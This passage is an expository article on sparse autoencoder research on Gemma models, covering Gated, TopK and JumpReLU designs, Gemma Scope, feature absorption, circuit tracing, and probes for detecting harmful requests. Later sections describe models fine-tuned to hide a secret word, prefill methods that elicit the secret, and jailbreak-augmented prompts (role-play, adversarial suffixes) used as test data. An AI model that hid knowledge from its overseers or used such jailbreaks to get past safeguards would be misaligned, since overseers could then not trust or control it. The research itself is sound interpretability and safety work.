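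The gate's output is always 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient for training. The team therefore applied the L1 penalty to the gate's reading before the cut-off. On its own, this penalty would push every reading down until no gate opened, so the team added a loss term that penalizes errors in reconstructing the activation from the positive gate readings alone. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the added term cannot alter the dictionary.

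The gate readings still shrink, but this does little harm. If "American" has a true size of 1 and λ is 1, its gate reading may fall to 0.5. That is positive, so the gate opens, and the other path can still output the full value of 1.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the design on a one-layer model, Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 7B. Gated SAEs need up to 50% more compute to train, so the standard SAEs received 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. The table pairs SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma 7B that recovered nearly the same amount of loss:

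| Activations | Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Reconstruction size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Standard | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.88 |
| Residual stream | Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 1.00 |
| MLP output | Standard | 56.8 | 87.23% | 0.89 |
| MLP output | Gated | 24.4 | 87.81% | 1.00 |
| Attention output | Standard | 32.6 | 85.95% | 0.80 |
| Attention output | Gated | 14.8 | 85.85% | 1.00 |

In each pair, the Gated SAE used fewer than half as many latents. Gated SAEs performed better at every site in Pythia and at all but one of the MLP and residual stream sites in Gemma.

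Correcting the sizes explained only a small part of the gain. The team took finished standard SAEs for the one-layer model, froze their directions, and trained only new scales and offsets for the latent values. This removed the shrinkage, but the repaired SAEs still did much worse than Gated ones, apparently because the L1 penalty had also led the standard SAEs to learn worse directions.

The comparison may still overstate the benefit. Standard SAEs tend to have many latents with very small values, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that deleting these latents after training might close some of the gap.

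### TopK SAEs

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a simpler solution, the TopK SAE, which keeps the *k* largest latent values for each activation and sets the others to zero. Since *k* fixes the number of active latents, training needs no sparsity penalty and minimises only the reconstruction error.

To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues held the set of active latents fixed and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. In standard SAEs these were higher on average than the encoder's values, but TopK SAEs showed no such bias.

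Gao and colleagues also dealt with *dead latents*, which stop activating during training and waste space in the dictionary. The DeepMind team had found these hard to predict. Two of its standard SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 7B differed only in λ, but 88% of the latents were alive in one and 3% in the other. The team reset dead latents periodically during training. Gao and colleagues instead started the encoder with the same directions as the decoder, and trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had missed. Only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without these measures.

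A TopK SAE must use the same number of latents for every token, even though a comma in a list probably needs fewer than the name of a famous athlete. Gao and colleagues thought it would be better to fix only the average number. A later variant, BatchTopK, does this by keeping the largest latent values across a batch of activations. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used it with an average of 64 active latents per molecule.

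### JumpReLU SAEs

The number of active latents can also vary if each latent has its own threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the encoder's ReLU with this function:

`JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0`

Training sets a separate positive threshold θ for each latent. A Gated SAE can compute exactly the same function as the July design because its two paths share directions. The July design is therefore mainly a new way to train the April one, with a single encoder path and no extra reconstruction task.

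Nanda had explained the benefit of the jump with a toy example in the Gated paper. Suppose interference from other features makes a latent's reading vary around 0 when its feature is absent, and that the reading varies around 2 when the feature is present. An ordinary ReLU that starts at 0 will respond to the noise about half the time. Starting it at 1 removes most of the noise, but the SAE then measures every value from 1 instead of 0. Doubling the result makes a reading of 2 correct again and distorts the others:

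| Reading | 0.5 (noise) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU starting at 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| ReLU starting at 1, doubled | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

JumpReLU SAEs also replace the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which charges λ for each active latent regardless of its value:

`loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · L0`

For an isolated latent of true size *a*, there are now two options worth comparing. If the SAE keeps the latent, it can report the correct value, so the error is zero and the loss is λ. Reporting a smaller value would add error and save nothing. If the SAE drops the latent, it pays no penalty but has an error of *a*². It should therefore keep the latent when *a*² is greater than λ, with its size intact. The best values under the two penalties, for λ = 1, are:

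| True size | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| L0 penalty | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |

### Training through a step

The L0 penalty brings back the problem of the missing gradient. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and a reading of 1.3 on some token. If the threshold rises, the loss for that token stays flat until the threshold reaches 1.3 and then jumps, so the slope of the loss doesn't show which way to move the threshold.

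The average loss over many tokens does have a slope, because some tokens will have readings between 1 and 1.01. Raising the threshold switches the latent off for those tokens. In the isolated case, each switch adds about θ² to the error and saves λ. If *p*(θ) describes how common readings near the threshold are, then:

`slope of the average loss = (θ² − λ) · p(θ)`

With θ = 1 and λ = 2, each switch adds 1 to the loss and removes 2, so the slope is negative and the threshold should rise. It should stop at √2, about 1.41, where θ² equals λ, by the same rule as before. When several latents are active together, a more general term replaces θ² to account for what the other latents already reconstruct.

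To estimate this slope during training, the team used *straight-through estimators*, an old technique for training networks that contain steps. The SAE calculates its output with the true step, but the backward pass replaces the step's slope of zero with an artificial slope, which is non-zero only when a reading falls inside a narrow window around the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved that averaging these artificial slopes over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the slope of the average loss. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few readings fall inside it, and a window that is too wide includes readings that aren't near the threshold.

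Training adjusts only the thresholds in response to the L0 penalty. It adjusts all the other parameters, including the directions, solely to improve the reconstruction, as in a TopK SAE.

### Comparing the designs on Gemma 2 9B

The team trained Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the newer Gemma 2 9B model. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. The SAEs covered the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at three layers, with a range of sparsity levels for each design.

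JumpReLU SAEs had a consistently lower delta loss than Gated SAEs at a given L0. They matched or slightly outperformed TopK SAEs, and took less compute to train than either type. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the design a "mild improvement" on existing methods. The team used it for Gemma Scope, which it released the same month.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these were often hard to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents, but 50 of them would supply at least five of the active latents on an average token. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* cites these latents as the reason the company kept the older L1 design for its own SAEs.

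### Were the latents easier to understand?

The team also asked people to judge latents without knowing which design had produced them, because lower delta loss does not make a latent more meaningful. In the study of Gemma 2 9B, five raters each examined one latent from each of 81 SAEs, 405 latents in total. They saw texts that activated each latent to different degrees and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly represented a single concept. The answers were distributed similarly for all three designs.

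An earlier study for the Gated paper had compared the interpretability of 342 latents from Gated and standard SAEs. With ratings of "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The difference was 0.40 for MLP outputs and almost zero for attention outputs and the residual stream. The team concluded that Gated latents were at least about as interpretable as standard ones, but could not show that they were better.

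Human ratings are slow to collect, so the team also had Gemini Flash, one of Google's language models, explain 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini wrote each explanation from texts marked with the latent's activations, then used it to predict the activations on the same texts without the marks. The predictions were slightly more accurate for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but scores varied widely within each design. An SAE with random weights scored much lower, though its average was still clearly above zero, so some apparent interpretability can come from the scoring method alone.

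Such scores can also reward explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored well, although it would be wrong about most of them.

None of these tests shows whether the language model uses a latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how well their measures reflected what makes an SAE useful, and recommended testing SAEs on tasks such as circuit analysis and controlling a model.

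### Warnings in the April update

The team had tried one such task, steering, before it published either redesign. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), published on 19 April 2024, summarised investigations that the team considered too small or unfinished for a paper. In the full version from Google DeepMind, Conmy and Nanda said they were uncertain how useful SAEs, or mechanistic interpretability in general, would be for safety. They wrote that mechanistic interpretability was not yet very useful for practical work on models, unlike training on human feedback or testing for dangerous capabilities.

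Conmy and Nanda started from a known steering vector for GPT-2 XL, the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm". Adding it to the prompt "I think you're" makes the model's continuation angrier. When they ran the activation for "Anger" through an SAE, the most active latent clearly represented anger, though it accounted for only 16% of the total latent activity. Adding this latent's direction alone produced more completions with angry words than the original vector did, for the same loss of accuracy on ordinary text. They took this as evidence that SAEs can find directions that affect the model's behaviour, and not just patterns in the data.

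A second vector, for weddings, gave mixed results. It was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The SAE found many latents with obvious meanings, including two for the word "wedding" and others for plurals and spaces. But a vector made only from these latents steered the model much less effectively than the original. Subtracting a few latents from the end of the negative sentence improved it drastically, though Conmy and Nanda did not know why. The SAE was more helpful for cleaning up the original vector, which improved when they removed the directions for spaces.

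Lewis Smith tested SAE dictionaries separately from their encoders by taking the decoders of several trained SAEs and using a search algorithm to choose the latents and their values. In a one-layer model, the best dictionary came from an SAE whose encoder used about 99 latents per token. It beat dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when the algorithm could use only a few latents. So the SAE with the most readable activations may not have learned the best directions.

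The team had also hoped to test SAEs on models with known features. According to Google DeepMind, the team tried compressed Tracr models, but ran into difficulties and came to doubt that such models could be compressed without changing their algorithms. A small model that Anthropic had built to study superposition was too simple to stand in for a language model. Smith wrote that the team still had no really good way to compare two SAEs except by studying their latents by hand, which was slow and difficult.

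## July 2024: Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, on 31 July 2024. The company called SAEs an immature technique and hoped that researchers elsewhere would help test and improve them and find uses for them.

### Contents

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each numbered layer contains an attention layer and an MLP layer. The team trained SAEs at up to three sites per numbered layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP layer.

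The table lists the width of each SAE, which is the number of latents in its dictionary. The base models were trained only to predict text, while the instruction-tuned model was trained further to answer users.

| Model | Every layer, all three sites | Selected layers, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | 16,000 and 65,000 | 32,000 to 1 million |
| 9B base (42 layers) | 16,000 and 131,000 | 32,000 to 1 million |
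| 27B base (46 layers) | none | 131,000 |
| 9B instruction-tuned (42 layers) | none | 16,000 and 131,000 |

The middle column alone accounts for 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 SAEs on the 2B model and 42 × 3 × 2 = 252 on the 9B model, 408 in total. The team trained several versions of each at different sparsity levels, so the release contains over 2,000 sets of weights. Counting one version of each SAE, the release has more than 30 million latents, though many probably duplicate each other.

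Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, built an interactive demonstration. One of Google DeepMind's example latents is active on idioms, including on "hot" in "hot cakes" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head".

### Why the team covered every layer

Most earlier SAE research had covered very small models or a single layer of a larger one. Some of the largest SAEs were trained on proprietary models, which outsiders could not study.

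An SAE at one layer can show that a "plays basketball" latent is active. To explain a circuit, a researcher must also find out which earlier latents produced that latent and which later ones depend on it. Describing the *Fact Finding* circuit in terms of latents, for example, would require SAEs on the outputs of the early MLP layers, the attention output of a later layer, and the residual stream in between. Researchers studying a new circuit do not know in advance which layers it will involve, so they need SAEs for all of them.

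Few outside groups could have trained such a suite. A probe or a steering vector takes little compute, but Google DeepMind used more than 20% as much compute on Gemma Scope as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. By the announcement's estimate, this was about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used by a larger model that helped train it.

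### Twenty pebibytes of activations

The team trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, the widest on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. An SAE's training data are activations, which take up far more space than text. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on the models, the residual stream of the 9B model has 3,584 dimensions. The team stored each number in 32 bits, or 4 bytes, so the activations for one site at one layer occupied:

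`8,000,000,000 tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes`

This is about 104 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 × 10¹² bytes). Google DeepMind puts the total for every layer and site of the two smaller models at about 17 pebibytes, each of which is 1,024 tebibytes. The longer training runs, the 27B model and some spare data brought the total to about 20 pebibytes.

The team stored the activations on disk instead of running the text through Gemma again for each new SAE. Storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. The team also needed the same activations repeatedly, because it trained SAEs with several sparsity levels at each site and wanted to be able to retrain them with different settings. Storage would have been less useful if the team had known all the settings in advance, since it could then have trained the SAEs while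 Gemma was producing the activations.

Reading the data fast enough was a separate problem. On eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, one training step for an SAE with 131,000 latents processed 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. For the 9B model's residual stream, this required reading about 59 megabytes per step, or 1.3 gigabytes per second. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. The team set up servers that read each batch once and passed it to several SAEs in training.

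### Reconstruction quality

Google DeepMind measured delta loss and a second quantity, the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), at different levels of L0:

`FVU = SAE's squared error / squared error from always guessing the average activation`

An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is no more accurate than using the average activation every time. Unlike delta loss, FVU counts every error equally, whether or not it affects the model's predictions.

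FVU was similar at the three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. This is probably because later layers receive everything through the stream, while a single attention or MLP layer adds only a small part of it. If a layer's output has a tenth of the stream's norm, a 20% error in that output is only a 2% error in the stream.

Reconstruction error also depended on a token's position in the text. It was close to zero at the start and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For attention outputs it levelled off after about 100 tokens, and for MLP outputs it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. The team suggested that attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on, whereas MLP layers mostly process short local patterns. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear trend.

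The SAEs performed best on a collection of mathematics problems, perhaps because the wording is formulaic. They performed worst on the proceedings of the European Parliament, which are in many languages. The team thought this was probably because they had trained the SAEs on the same kind of text as the first Gemma models, most of it in English. Gemma Scope's errors are therefore likely to be larger on multilingual text.

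SAEs trained on the base model worked surprisingly well on the instruction-tuned one. The team had the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses and reconstructed its activations with both kinds of SAE. The base SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than the SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model, but the gap in FVU was larger. One explanation is that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new chat features that have little effect on predicting the next token. The base SAEs would miss these new features, which would raise FVU more than delta loss.

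On the users' prompts, inserting a base SAE sometimes improved the chatbot's predictions. Instruction tuning teaches a model to write good answers, not to predict what users will ask, so a reconstruction closer to the base model may predict the question better. A low delta loss therefore does not always mean that an SAE has captured what a model does.

Gemma Scope also includes transcoders for every MLP layer of the 2B model. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse set of latents, so it describes the layer's calculation as well as the result. At the same L0, these transcoders had a higher delta loss than the SAEs on MLP outputs. Earlier researchers had found the opposite in a small GPT-2 model, and the team could not tell whether the larger model, the training method or a mistake in one of the implementations caused the difference.

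### What the team left open

Google DeepMind acknowledged that researchers still had no agreed way to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. Its paper ends with a list of open problems. Some concern using SAEs to improve performance on real-world tasks, "compared to fair baselines", such as detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and comparing SAE latents with ordinary steering vectors. Others concern whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model at all. The team had thus used a large amount of compute to train SAEs before it knew whether they were better than simpler tools for any practical purpose, and releasing them allowed many more people to test this.

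### Feature splitting and absorption

Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better at the same L0, but some of their extra latents divide concepts that narrower SAEs already represent. For example, a latent for mathematics in a small SAE may be replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. The team did not know whether splitting makes SAEs more or less useful. To help others study it, they released series of SAEs for layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, with widths that double from 16,000 to 524,000 latents.

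In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to study splitting in the task of identifying a word's first letter, which has clear right answers. In one SAE they found separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and words that start with a capital "L". They detected such splits by training classifiers that could use only a limited number of latents. If adding a second latent greatly improved the classifier for a letter, the concept had probably split in two. Splits like this do little harm, because a researcher can find both latents and combine them.

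Chanin and colleagues also found a more serious problem they called *feature absorption*, where a narrow latent is active in place of a broader one on some of the inputs that fit the broader one. In an SAE at layer 3 of the 2B model, latent 6510 was active on most words that start with "s", and a researcher reading examples would have labelled it "starts with S". But it was not active on "short". Latent 1085 was active on that word and its other forms instead.

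The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1), so that the activation for "short" is (1, 1). An SAE can represent it in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent | 1 × (1, 0) | inactive |
| "Short" latent | 1 × (0, 1) | 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) |
| Reconstruction | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
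| L0 penalty | 2λ | λ |
| L1 penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption has the lower penalty under either L0 or L1. The encoder can switch off the first latent by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 for "short" and still gives 1 for other words that start with "s". The penalty is lower because "short" always starts with "s". In an artificial dataset with four features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one occurred only with another.

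To check that this had happened in Gemma, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for "starts with S" and compared its direction with the latents. The "short" latent pointed about a fifth as strongly in the probe's direction as the main latent, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" latent from the activation greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing only the part of the latent that didn't lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

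The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own for two other model families, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs they evaluated identified first letters as well as linear probes did. Latents in very sparse SAEs were usually right when active but missed many words, while latents in less sparse SAEs missed fewer words but were more often wrong when active. Missed cases are the greater concern for safety work, because a latent for deception could be inactive during a kind of deception that no researcher had examined.

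### Latents for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to study hallucination, asking whether a model represents the difference between a name it has facts about and one it does not. Ferrando and Obeso had tried out the suite before its release, and their co-authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had helped to build it.

They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked Gemma for facts about each, such as a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They left out the rest. For every latent in every layer, they then calculated:

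`score = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active`

They chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest, to avoid choosing one that worked only for films. They searched for a "known" latent in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best latents were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the "known" latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" latent on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

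Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the 2B model, the "unknown" latent was active on 53% of the titles and the "known" latent on 6%. The difference is in the right direction, but the "unknown" latent missed almost half of the songs. Some titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons, which could partly explain the misses. In the 9B model, the "known" latent was active on 22% of the titles.

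The latents also affected whether the chatbot version of Gemma answered questions. Adding the "unknown" direction made the 2B chatbot refuse almost every question in samples of 100. It also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly and led the chatbot to make up facts about an invented player, Wilson Brown. Both directions came from SAEs trained on the base model, so instruction tuning apparently reused something the model had already learned.

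Ferrando and colleagues found part of the mechanism in the attention heads that copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt, as in *Fact Finding*. These heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention in the 2B model, as though it were stopping the lookup. The evidence was weaker in the 9B model, where the top "unknown" latent had a significantly larger effect than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the top "unknown" latent had a significantly larger effect in all ten, but adding the "known" direction did not reduce refusals.

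These experiments are good evidence that the directions can control refusals, but weaker evidence that they normally determine whether the model refuses, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream. Deleting the "unknown" direction from the model's weights is a more natural test, and it greatly reduced refusals in the 2B model. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) studies the same two latents to distinguish the effects of steering from the model's normal behavior.

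Ferrando and colleagues also needed labels for which entities were known before they could pick out the latents, and anyone with those labels can train a linear probe. The SAE would have an advantage only if its latents were easier to understand than a probe's direction or applied more generally.

### Circuits and secrets

The transcoders, a small part of the release, became the basis for the kind of circuit work the team had hoped for. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced software that draws an *attribution graph* for a prompt. The graph shows which latents were active and an estimate of how much each contributed to later latents and to the answer. The software's graphs for Gemma 2 2B use the Gemma Scope transcoders.

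For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that latents for Texas became active first and contributed to latents that promote the answer "Austin". The model therefore worked out the state as an intermediate step, but the graph also contained direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time the researchers wrote.

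Such a graph explains one prompt, not how the model stores facts about capitals in general. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders often leave too much of the activations unreconstructed to trace the important paths. Transcoders can also misrepresent a calculation. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show latents for particular combinations of numbers, like entries in a lookup table.

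*Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the successor suite, listed finding a model's secrets among the areas of safety research that the first suite had made possible. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and the word did not appear in its training data for the game. Rajamanoharan and Nanda were again co-authors.

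The researchers looked for the word in layer 32 while the model gave its hints. One method took the most active latents of a Gemma Scope SAE and matched them to words. Another, the *logit lens*, used the model's own final step to convert the activations at that layer directly into predicted words. They also gave the hints to a separate language model and asked it to guess. The table shows how often each method found the word at least once in ten attempts:

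| Method | Guesses per attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1 | 35% |
| Logit lens | 1 | 35% |
| SAE | 5 | 55% |
| Logit lens | 5 | 75% |
| Another model reading the hints | 1 | 95% |

Cywiński and colleagues note that the logit lens is particularly suited to single-token secrets, and that reading hints would not work on a model that gave none. They thought SAEs might do better on more complex secrets.

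A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), tested two other kinds of secret: an encrypted instruction and the user's gender. SAEs helped another language model guess the secrets, but the most effective technique was to write the beginning of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. This does not require examining the model's internals.

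## The test: detecting harmful requests with autoencoders and with linear probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the DeepMind team's own test of SAEs on a practical task, recognising prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. Linear probes, which read the model's activations directly, did better than classifiers built from SAE latents.

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems, such as recognising deception, they should already make something new possible. They looked for a downstream task, one that researchers can state and score without mentioning interpretability. It also had to matter to other people and give SAEs a plausible advantage. Coming close to a good baseline by a different method would also have been encouraging.

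### The prediction

A probe trained on labelled prompts can learn patterns that do not carry over to other data. Some are noise, such as a name that happens to appear only in the harmful training examples. Researchers can detect this by testing the probe on new examples from the same dataset. Others are *spurious correlations*, which hold throughout the dataset but not elsewhere. For example, most of the harmful examples might happen to mention computers. Such correlations are harder to detect because a probe that relies on one will fail only on data of a different kind, called out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

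An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, one for each dimension of the residual stream, so it can combine many faint cues. A *k-sparse SAE probe* can use only *k* latents. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would have one latent or a small cluster of them for each concept. On these assumptions, a sparse probe would use those latents rather than the faint cues.

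Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do better on data similar to its training data, because it learns from labels and the SAE does not. They thought the sparse probes might do better on out-of-distribution data.

### The prompts

The labels described what the user wanted, not how the model responded. A harmful request still counted as harmful if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

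The team made the prompts harder to classify in two ways. It added jailbreaks to harmful requests, which made them look less harmful. It also put harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a passage, so that the prompt contained alarming language but did not ask the model to act on it. The OOD set came from different sources and used different jailbreaks and rewrites:

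| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play and an adversarial suffix | Two others |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |
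| Examples | 4,046 for training and 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

Where jailbreaks differed in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training data, which made the OOD test more demanding.

The probes use activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, where the team found the results most reliable. A prompt has an activation at every token, but the probe has to give one answer for the whole prompt. Taking each latent's highest value across the prompt generally worked best. Using only the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well, and the team suspected that the model gathers information about harmfulness there.

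### Nearly perfect linear probes

Smith and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, only one of the six possible pairs, 0.4 and 0.5, is in the wrong order, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

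The linear probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the OOD data, so it misordered only about one pair in a thousand when the datasets, jailbreaks and rewrites were all new. AUROC measures only the ordering, so a developer who wanted to block harmful prompts would still have to choose a cut-off and check how many harmless prompts it blocked.

A single latent from the original Gemma Scope SAEs did much worse and could not fit the training data. The team then tried probes with 2 to 50 latents, chosen in two ways. In the first, they ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts. In the second, they trained a classifier with an L1 penalty, kept the latents it used, and retrained without the penalty. The two methods gave similar results.

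Smith and colleagues write that about 20 latents are enough for a probe to fit the training data, and also that five or more largely close the gap to the linear probe. Both can be true if the first five latents bring most of the improvement and fitting the rest of the training data takes about 20. On out-of-distribution data, some gap generally remained at every probe size they tried.

They call this remaining gap "small" in one place and the OOD performance "distinctly worse" in another. Both can be fair when the baseline is almost perfect. For example, a sparse probe with an AUROC of 0.98 would trail the linear probe by only 0.019 but misorder 20 times as many pairs.

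The result was the opposite of the prediction. The sparse probes lost accuracy on out-of-distribution data, while the linear probe did not, although it had almost as many weights as training examples. The sparse probes had not simply learned noise, because they were nearly perfect on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on.

### Information lost in the reconstruction

A sparse probe might fail because it uses too few latents, or because the SAE does not represent the necessary information at all. To help separate these possibilities, the team trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. Such a probe can draw on every active latent. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes on the true activations:

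| SAE | Training | In-distribution test | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, the probes on reconstructions scored about 0.95 and 0.96 on OOD data. The SAEs kept almost all the information needed to classify familiar prompts, but lost some that helped with unfamiliar ones.

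Smith and colleagues concluded that the SAEs were probably discarding relevant information. The experiment does not quite prove this, because the reconstruction could still contain the information in a form that the probe did not learn to use from its training examples. Training a probe on reconstructions of OOD prompts would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Finetuning on chat data

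The original SAEs may have had an unfair disadvantage because of their training data. The team had trained Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations with replies written by the model. Since detecting harmful requests is mostly a problem for chatbots, the team suspected that the SAEs had missed features that matter mainly in chat.

The team trained new SAEs entirely on chat data, and also finetuned existing ones by training them further on it for a relatively short time. Both approaches helped about equally. With finetuned SAEs, the best single latent came close to the linear probe on OOD data in some cases, but overall, finetuning closed only about half the gap.

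Varying the finetuning made little difference. The team tried starting from SAEs for the base model or for the chat model, and starting before the original training had finished. They also reset some latents at random, in case the existing ones were all "already taken" and could not adapt to chat features. Adding the probe's training prompts to the finetuning data did not help significantly either. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements might be too noisy to show small differences, which a larger set of prompts might reveal.

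They recommended training an SAE on pretraining data and then finetuning it on a small amount of chat data. Google DeepMind later made the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 this way.

### Why the sparse probes did worse

Smith and colleagues suggested four explanations, which have different implications for SAEs:

| Possible explanation | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect SAE could produce a poor sparse probe |
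| The combination is simple, but the latents represent the concepts imprecisely | Better SAEs might solve the problem |
| Some of the necessary directions are missing from the dictionary | A more complete dictionary might solve the problem |
| The latents represent spurious cues as well as they represent real ones | Sparsity gives no protection, but researchers could remove misleading latents |

They guessed that several of these were true at once. If harmful intent is not a simple concept for the model, SAEs could be seriously limited, because people want to detect harmful intent either way. It could also mean that "harmful" is a vague label that depends on the labeller's judgement, but then it is surprising that the linear probe worked so well on datasets from different sources.

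The experiment with reconstructions suggests that complexity is not the whole explanation. A probe on the reconstruction can use any number of latents, yet it still did worse on out-of-distribution data. Imprecise latents or missing directions could explain this.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found a clear case of an imprecise latent. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after they translated the text into French. The latent was not active on the French phrase at all. They also removed latents that seemed irrelevant to the task. Where this helped, it recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost on out-of-distribution data, which is evidence that spurious latents were not the main cause of the loss.

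The encoder may be at fault even when the dictionary is good. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes an artificial example with three concepts stored in superposition. The training data paired the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. SAEs failed on the missing pair even when their training included the correct values of the concepts. An iterative search for a sparse combination recovered all three. Linear probes also failed on new combinations in this setting, so their success at detecting harmful requests does not show that they can handle every kind of unfamiliar data.

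### Was the comparison fair?

One reader of Smith and colleagues' post argued that a linear probe was bound to perform better. The researchers had chosen a concept in advance and supplied labelled examples of it, and a linear probe is designed to find the best direction for detecting such a concept. An SAE's latents contain less information than the activation and are mostly linear functions of it, so a sparse probe on them can compute roughly a subset of what a linear probe can.

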